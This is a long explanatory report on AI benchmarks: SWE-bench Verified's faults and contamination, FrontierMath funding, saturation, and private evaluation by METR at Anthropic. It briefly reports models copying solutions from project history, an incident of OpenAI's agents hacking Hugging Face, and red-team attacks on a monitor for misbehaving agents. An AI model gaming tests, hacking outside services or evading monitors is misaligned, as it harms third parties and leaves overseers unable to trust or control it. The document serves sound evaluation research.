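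This is weak evidence about real tests, because the result comes almost entirely from the assumption. When the researchers made the tests secret but kept the weights the same, no benchmark moved consistently in either direction. The simulated companies never memorize questions. The change in weights represents contamination and every other difference between public and secret tests, so even the ten narrower gaps don't show that secrecy stops real companies from training on test questions. The researchers also set the weights by hand. When they included a test of expert knowledge among the opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs.

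The simulation does suggest checking whether a secret test's hidden questions reward the abilities in its published description. The test's keeper could do this, but outsiders would struggle to notice a mismatch.

### Why a test-maker takes the money

Epoch says it approached several potential funders before making the deal with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Neither side has published the price of the full benchmark, but a LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI ordered 300. At the advertised rates, those 300 would cost $90,000 to $300,000, and a project lead on $200,000 a year for seven months would add about $117,000. The total would be roughly $200,000 to $420,000 before any other staff, overhead or payment for problems Epoch rejected.

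Even the low figures were significant for Epoch at the time. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $4.1 million in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and Epoch's largest donor. By the commenter's estimate, FrontierMath would have used between a tenth and a half of that grant. Coefficient Giving later gave only $70,000 specifically for FrontierMath, to improve it.

A philanthropist who pays for a benchmark gets the same public scores as everyone else. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, also got a hard test that it could run in private whenever it liked, while its rivals could not. Esposito and Zhang describe a problem in which a benchmark's maker captures too little of its value to keep investing. Selling private access was one way for Epoch to address this, but that access was also the main reason to doubt OpenAI's score.

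Laboratories have kept paying Epoch since the controversy. Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath in 2026, although a competitor owned most of the problems. OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data the same year. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence in such work, charges at least as much as industry consultants would, and uses any profit to subsidize its public research.

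Epoch needs this money less now because Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026. It has also found a less compromising way to charge companies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, and Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. It promises to offer that access uniformly and never exclusively. Each company gets less of an advantage for its fee than OpenAI did in 2024 and may be willing to pay less, but several can share the cost.

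## SWE-bench Verified: how a common coding test was adopted and abandoned

SWE-bench, a programming test, put all its tasks and solutions online, whereas Epoch kept FrontierMath's problems secret. Rival companies came to use SWE-bench as a common measure. OpenAI produced the best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and abandoned it eighteen months later.

### One task

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a free Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair, and must edit the code to fix the mistake. A program then runs a test hidden from the model, which calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the result is 2*x/(x-1). It also runs older tests to check that the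 edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a fair task because the report describes exactly what the hidden test checks.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took existing tasks and tests from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", often with new tests to show that they work. The researchers, most of them at Princeton, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the human programmers' fixes changed an average of about 33 lines.

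This method produced thousands of realistic tasks that a computer could mark. But people had written each test to confirm one particular fix, so a different fix that worked equally well could fail. The fixes were also on the public web, where AI companies collect training data.

### From 2% to a standard launch score

The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its edit without running any code. When the researchers instead gave it exactly the files that needed changing, it solved 4.8%.

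In March 2024 the startup Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent for programming. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* compares Devin's score of 13.86% with the previous best of 1.96%. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly sampled tasks. The margin of error of about 3 points is too small to explain the gap, but the two systems had worked under very different conditions. Devin could look through the whole project, run code and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes, so the gap reflects the software around the model as well as the model itself. Cognition acknowledged that the earlier results were not strictly comparable.

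Cognition also noticed a faulty task whose hidden test required the exact wording of an error message, which a programmer could not have known. When Cognition let Devin see the tests in advance, Devin solved 23% of a sample of 100 tasks.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was. It therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on Verified, up from 16% on the full test. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

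OpenAI's competitors could accept its cleaned-up version of the test because OpenAI kept no advantage in it. The original SWE-bench team had taken part in the cleanup, and anyone could download the tasks and the reviewers' notes. With FrontierMath, by contrast, OpenAI later bought exclusive access. Each company still ran SWE-bench Verified itself, with its own software around the model.

According to OpenAI, Verified became a standard score in frontier model launches. It ranked only seventh in Baack and colleagues' count for 2025, but that count includes image and speech models.

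### Why companies stayed with it

Once several companies report scores on a test, buyers start to suspect that a company without a score did poorly. A company can often withhold a bad score safely because buyers can't tell whether it ran the test. But buyers could reasonably guess that any company selling a coding model had run Verified, because the test was free to download and the company would want to know its score.

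The first company to report results on a better test has no rival scores to compare with its own. It could test its competitors' models itself, but readers would then have to trust a company's tests of its rivals. Suppose six companies each report only one test, and a comparison with one rival is worth 1 on the old test and 2 on the better one.

| Rivals that have already switched | Value of staying | Value of switching |
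|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | 0 |
| **One** | 4 | 2 |
| **Two** | 3 | 4 |

With these invented numbers, two companies must accept a loss before the others have a reason to follow. This is a stag hunt, and a convener could solve it by getting three companies to switch on the same day. A company could also report both tests for a while, which removes most of the risk of switching but keeps the old test in use, because nobody wants to be the first to drop it.

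Adding tasks to a benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, which discourages repairs. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that researchers could keep adding tasks from after a model's training date, which the model could not have memorized, but Verified kept the same 500 tasks.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

The top score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole test. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 had solved consistently.

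In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests look for a new function named get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work beyond what was described. One description mentions only one bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

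A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, was failing about 95 tasks, so perhaps only 13 or 14 of its failures were due to the model rather than the tasks. On the 418 remaining tasks in Verified, it could have scored as high as 97%, so a cleaner version of the test would have been close to saturated. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

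Some models also solved tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. For one of these tasks, the tests required an option called edit_only that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model therefore got credit partly for what it remembered about the project. This doesn't prove that it had memorized the solution, because a human expert on that software might have known about the option too.

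OpenAI then looked for direct evidence of contamination. It gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question three other models about each task over 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 wasn't giving too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers in training. But OpenAI published selected examples without saying how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can use the examples to correct the scores.

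### The same name for different tests

Companies and outside testers also reported scores under the same name that came from different tasks or different software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the nonprofit's own results, covers only the 484 tasks that Epoch had validated on its computers. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 tasks scores 80%, but it would score 82.6% on Epoch's set if it failed all 16 of the missing tasks. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 random tasks to save money. At a score of 80%, its margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 3.5 for the full set.

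Differences in software can matter much more. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early setup and 28.3% with a better one. The SWE-bench website now has a view that shows results for every model in the same simple environment. This makes the models comparable, but it may not show what each can do with the software its maker sells. Epoch substantially upgraded its setup in February 2026, so a change in its scores around that time may have little to do with the models.

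### OpenAI moves to SWE-bench Pro

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. As an interim replacement, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three groups. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Another 858 are secret, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. For the first two groups, the researchers chose projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. The best model on the public tasks solved 43.6% of them, and a different model did best on the startups' code, solving 17.8%.

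These low scores do not show how much memorization had inflated the results on Verified, because Pro's tasks are much harder. The average human solution changes 107 lines in four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines changed. Scale AI also stopped each model after 50 steps. But it gave the models a list of requirements and, where necessary, the function names used in the tests, which should have made the tasks easier.

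The startup code doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, but Deng and colleagues attribute that gap to the difficulty of commercial software. The 858 secret tasks would provide a better comparison because the researchers built that set to resemble the public one, but they were saving it for later checks and reported no results on it. OpenAI ran its memory probe on Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

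Pro did not last long either. When OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on July 8, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (The starting figure is well below the 43.6% in Scale AI's paper, perhaps because the setup was different.) OpenAI had audited this test too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed them, as did a separate group of engineers.

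| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro (public tasks), July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks in the test** | 500 | 731 |
| **Tasks reviewed closely** | 138 | 286 |
| **Tasks judged faulty** | 82 | 200 by the agents, 249 by the engineers |
| **Share of the whole test** | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |
| **Top score** | 80.9% | 80.3% |

OpenAI's audits found faults in a larger share of all tasks in Pro than in Verified. Its published figures, about 30% for Pro and 59.4% for Verified, suggest the opposite because the Verified figure covers only the tasks OpenAI closely reviewed. That review left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so Verified may have more faults than the audit found. One task in Pro asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

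If the engineers were right, Pro's top score is higher than it should be. They judged 34.1% of the tasks faulty, including 9.4% where the main problem was that the tests were too lenient. The other 24.7% would be expected to reject correct solutions or mislead the model, which should limit scores to about 75%. The best model scored five points more. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements or found the answers somewhere, or the engineers may have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could still solve.

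Some models had copied the solution from the project's own record of past changes, so Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a repaired setup that hides this record and blocks access to GitHub. Scores from the original and repaired setups may therefore measure different things.

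OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro and named no replacement. It had something to gain from this. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction came as OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with the previous model had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests in Artificial Analysis's results. The decision still looks justified, because an outside group had already dropped Pro for a different fault and anyone can examine the public tasks.

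### No common successor

The industry did not move to a new test together. OpenAI announced on its own that it was dropping Verified, and could only recommend that others do the same. Epoch still lists Verified but labels it "Flawed". Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE three weeks before OpenAI stopped supporting Pro. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other tests, none of them a version of SWE-bench.

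Cognition, which had used SWE-bench to launch Devin, now publishes its own coding test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions of the test. Cognition's model, SWE-2, came third on the old version with 50.0% and last on the new one with 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 led both. A company that wanted to rig its own test would be very unlikely to publish that result, but rivals still have to accept a competitor's choice of tasks and grading rules.

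New tests can also show different gaps between the same models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers. The engineers could not base a task on a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and 76 of the tasks are secret. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, whose tasks are also original. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 40.0%, and DeepSeek between 32% and 34%.

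This is partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current frontier models found difficult and gave partial credit for incomplete solutions. The two tests also use different software around the models. A buyer who saw only DeepSWE would probably choose the cheapest of the four models, while one who saw only ExpertCrowd-SWE would pay more for one of the two leaders. When Verified was the common test, buyers could at least compare models using scores from the same test, although those scores were flawed.

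### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, including the original SWE-bench. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. To measure this, they take the gap between the first and fifth models, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, and calculate

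*S* = exp(−*R*²)

An *S* near 1 means chance could easily explain the differences among the top five. On Math-500, a set of 500 math problems, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and *S* is 0.92. They call saturation "high" when *S* is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation.

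The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the standard error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions, so Math-500's 500 problems count as about 22. With the usual formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and *S* about 0.14, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to all the benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking by saturation changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study is more reliable on which benchmarks are more saturated than on how many are saturated.

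The index also measures only the first half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as highly saturated while models still fail many of its questions. LiveBench, for example, got an *S* of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%. They call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend by itself was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

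Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, and the researchers conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturate as often as the rest, about 48% of the time, there is a 7% chance that none of the four would be saturated. With so few private benchmarks, any result would have been weak evidence about whether secrecy helps, including the lack of a difference that the researchers found.

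Saturation is also a poor measure of whether secrecy works, because even a test that stays secret will saturate once models are good enough to solve it, as happened with the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

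## Outside testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI: what private evaluations can show the public

When SWE-bench Verified became unreliable, the companies that had advertised scores on it still had to decide which models to release. They could do so without a public benchmark because they also run private evaluations, which are tests whose questions, results or terms are not public.

### What a company learns from its own tests

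A company choosing between two versions of a model can test both on the same tasks, chosen to resemble its customers' work, with the same software and computing budget, then read the failures one by one. Because the results are for its own use, it gains nothing by looking only at the five most flattering. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* claims that researchers at frontier laboratories leave academic benchmarks to the marketing staff and rely on human judges instead. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so this claim is partly advertising. Companies also use private tests to raise public scores, as Meta did when it tried 27 variants on Arena before launching Llama 4.

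Other private tests check whether models are dangerous. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report. Anthropic had relied on evidence that was not public. METR notes that this evidence included an internal set of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models.

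Outsiders have good reasons to discount such results. Suppose a company announces that its new model makes 40% fewer errors than the old one on 1,000 private tasks. Nobody else can check whether the tasks are typical or the marking is fair. A rival has its own private tasks, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared. If errors had risen by 40%, the company would probably not have announced the result. Explaining the result in detail might also reveal customers' data or training methods, which gives the company an excuse to say little.

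### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own internal safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies temporarily eased safeguards that normally surround their models, so the results describe the models more than the products customers were using.

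According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies checked whether the models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse, or had abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight. They also tested for whistleblowing, in which a model reports a user's apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. Each company published its findings in its own blog post.

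Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

A rival is in some ways an ideal tester, since it has the expertise to find faults and no wish to hide them. But it might exaggerate them, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more believable than its criticism of GPT-4o. The two companies might also go easy on each other because each could retaliate. Buyers could not use the exercise to judge which company's models were safer, because OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen different tests, and whether it is better to refuse a question or risk a wrong answer depends on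 the customer.

The exchange does not seem to have become routine. OpenAI presented it as a demonstration that laboratories could work together, and a demonstration need not be repeated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a more general reason in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies find it very hard, both socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private, and that laboratories' attempts to do so have proved very difficult.

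Mutual testing also becomes unwieldy as more companies join. Two companies need two sets of tests, one in each direction. Six companies would need 30, and each would have to open its models to five competitors. A single outside tester could cover all six companies with six sets of tests.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze the data.

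This gave METR information that no launch announcement could provide. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped suddenly once, with no lasting change in its rate. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to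 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

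Staff impressions were a poor substitute for measurement. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by as much, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

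METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public version of the August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have conveyed the evidence better.

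METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had much less basis for questioning the company's account.

### Why Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence

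METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

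Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason. If AI-driven research is becoming dangerously fast, a detailed account of how Anthropic reached that speed could help other developers speed up too. Both reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

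Redactions do not always matter this much. After METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version omitted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of it affected METR's conclusions. At Anthropic, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff did not all agree on the result. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

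The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

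Byrne's request shows a weakness in Anthropic's argument. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises not to publish it. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A committee would also need specialists to judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence well. Mowshowitz, who thinks it was worth accepting the redactions to get any report at all, suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company.

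### Evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can observe a model during training and question the people who make the decisions, while testers who arrive just before a launch see only the finished model.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report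 their findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR as an evaluator on October 15 and also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Anthropic said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives METR's terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

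These terms are much better for METR than its earlier ones. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have entirely blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report.

| METR or Accenture at Anthropic | What the evaluators could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
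| **METR's misalignment review, October 2026** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, but did neither |
| **METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026** | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| **METR's embedded team, announced October 2026** | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | No veto; redactions only in set categories |
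| **Accenture's embedded team, announced September 2026** | Access comparable to an employee's | No standards yet for reporting |

A veto makes even favorable reviews less credible, because readers who know that Anthropic could have stopped a critical review cannot tell whether the published ones are typical. The new terms remove that doubt for METR's embedded team. They may not prevent another heavily redacted report, since a category such as model architecture could cover much of what METR would need to show.

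Among the projects METR lists, the nearest equivalent at OpenAI was much shorter. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving AI agents. They published their work in October 2026 and reported new vulnerabilities. METR had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its summer release, and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In these projects METR saw particular systems and events, whereas the team at Anthropic can follow the company's work from day to day.

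### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems to fall short on operational independence, because its programmers rely on Claude Code, which gives the firm a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic's money, though the loss might hurt Faculty.

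METR has less of a money problem. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic. But it still needs access, which only the companies can give. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

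Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Six people also cannot follow everything that happens in a company of Anthropic's size. After the essay appeared, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications. That answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement.

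METR has published criticism of Anthropic, so the charge that it is too close to the company to be critical is harder to sustain. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Among other faults, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk.

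The November finding is weaker evidence of independence. Amodei had been calling since September for the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research. METR's estimate supports that argument, and White's letter uses it that way. Investors might also welcome the news that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before. Still, Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

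### Trusting the tester instead of the evidence

The best argument for private evaluation is that a tester with a reputation to lose can make a result believable without publishing the details, so the company doesn't have to share its secrets with rivals. Financial audits work in a similar way. Few investors ever see a company's invoices, but they trust its accounts partly because an auditor who signed false ones could lose its other clients.

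The argument depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a tester gains something worth 1 by softening a report, perhaps because the company then renews its access, and would lose 5 if outsiders found out. The tester does better by staying honest as long as the chance of discovery is above 20%. If readers can examine the evidence, that chance might be 40%. If redactions cut it to 10%, the tester can expect to gain more than it loses by softening the report. Many testers would stay honest anyway, but outsiders would then be relying on the testers' character rather than their self-interest.

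When the evidence stays hidden, someone therefore has to keep the risk of discovery high. This could be a second tester with the same access or a committee that reads the full report in confidence. The tester also needs enough money from other sources, and enough other companies willing to give it access, to survive if one company shuts it out.

A record of unwelcome findings also helps readers trust a tester. Say readers think there is a 70% chance that a tester is rigorous rather than friendly to the company. They believe a rigorous tester would criticize the company in 30% of its reports, and a friendly one in only 5%. If the first report is critical, readers should raise their estimate to 93%. If instead the first three reports are all favorable, they should lower it to 48%, even though all three may be correct. So a good tester at a well-run company may struggle to earn trust through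 its verdicts alone.

Cotra's answer is to publish the evidence wherever possible. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that METR is not lying, Cotra writes, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators show their methods and evidence, others can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows a partial solution. METR read drafts of the risk report with and without redactions, so it could tell what public readers would miss.

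Reputation also cannot guarantee that the tester saw enough evidence, and even an honest tester can be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. During the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

### Why a good report on one company does not rank it

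Even if everyone accepted METR's estimate, it would not show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. A company that used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gains 20 has doubled its rate, but a rival that has gained a steady 25 points a year is still improving faster and may have started ahead. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later speed-up look larger than it is.

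Even similar tests at two companies can be hard to compare. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, seven months before the OpenAI work came out. One METR employee spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities, while two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's. If the testers had found, for example, four vulnerabilities at Anthropic and six at OpenAI, OpenAI would have more known vulnerabilities but fewer per person-week of testing. That rate would not settle which company's monitoring was weaker, because testers usually find the easiest vulnerabilities first and the systems were different.

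Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedding an evaluator in a company mainly improves access. The evaluator can investigate whatever seems most worrying there, which is a good way to find unexpected problems. But if the investigation is different at each company, readers cannot compare the results directly.

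METR came closer to a common exercise in its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined four rival companies in one project. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR then wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve which non-public evidence it could publish. A company that compared badly with the others could therefore withhold approval for the non-public evidence showing this.

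## ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis: independent groups that test every model

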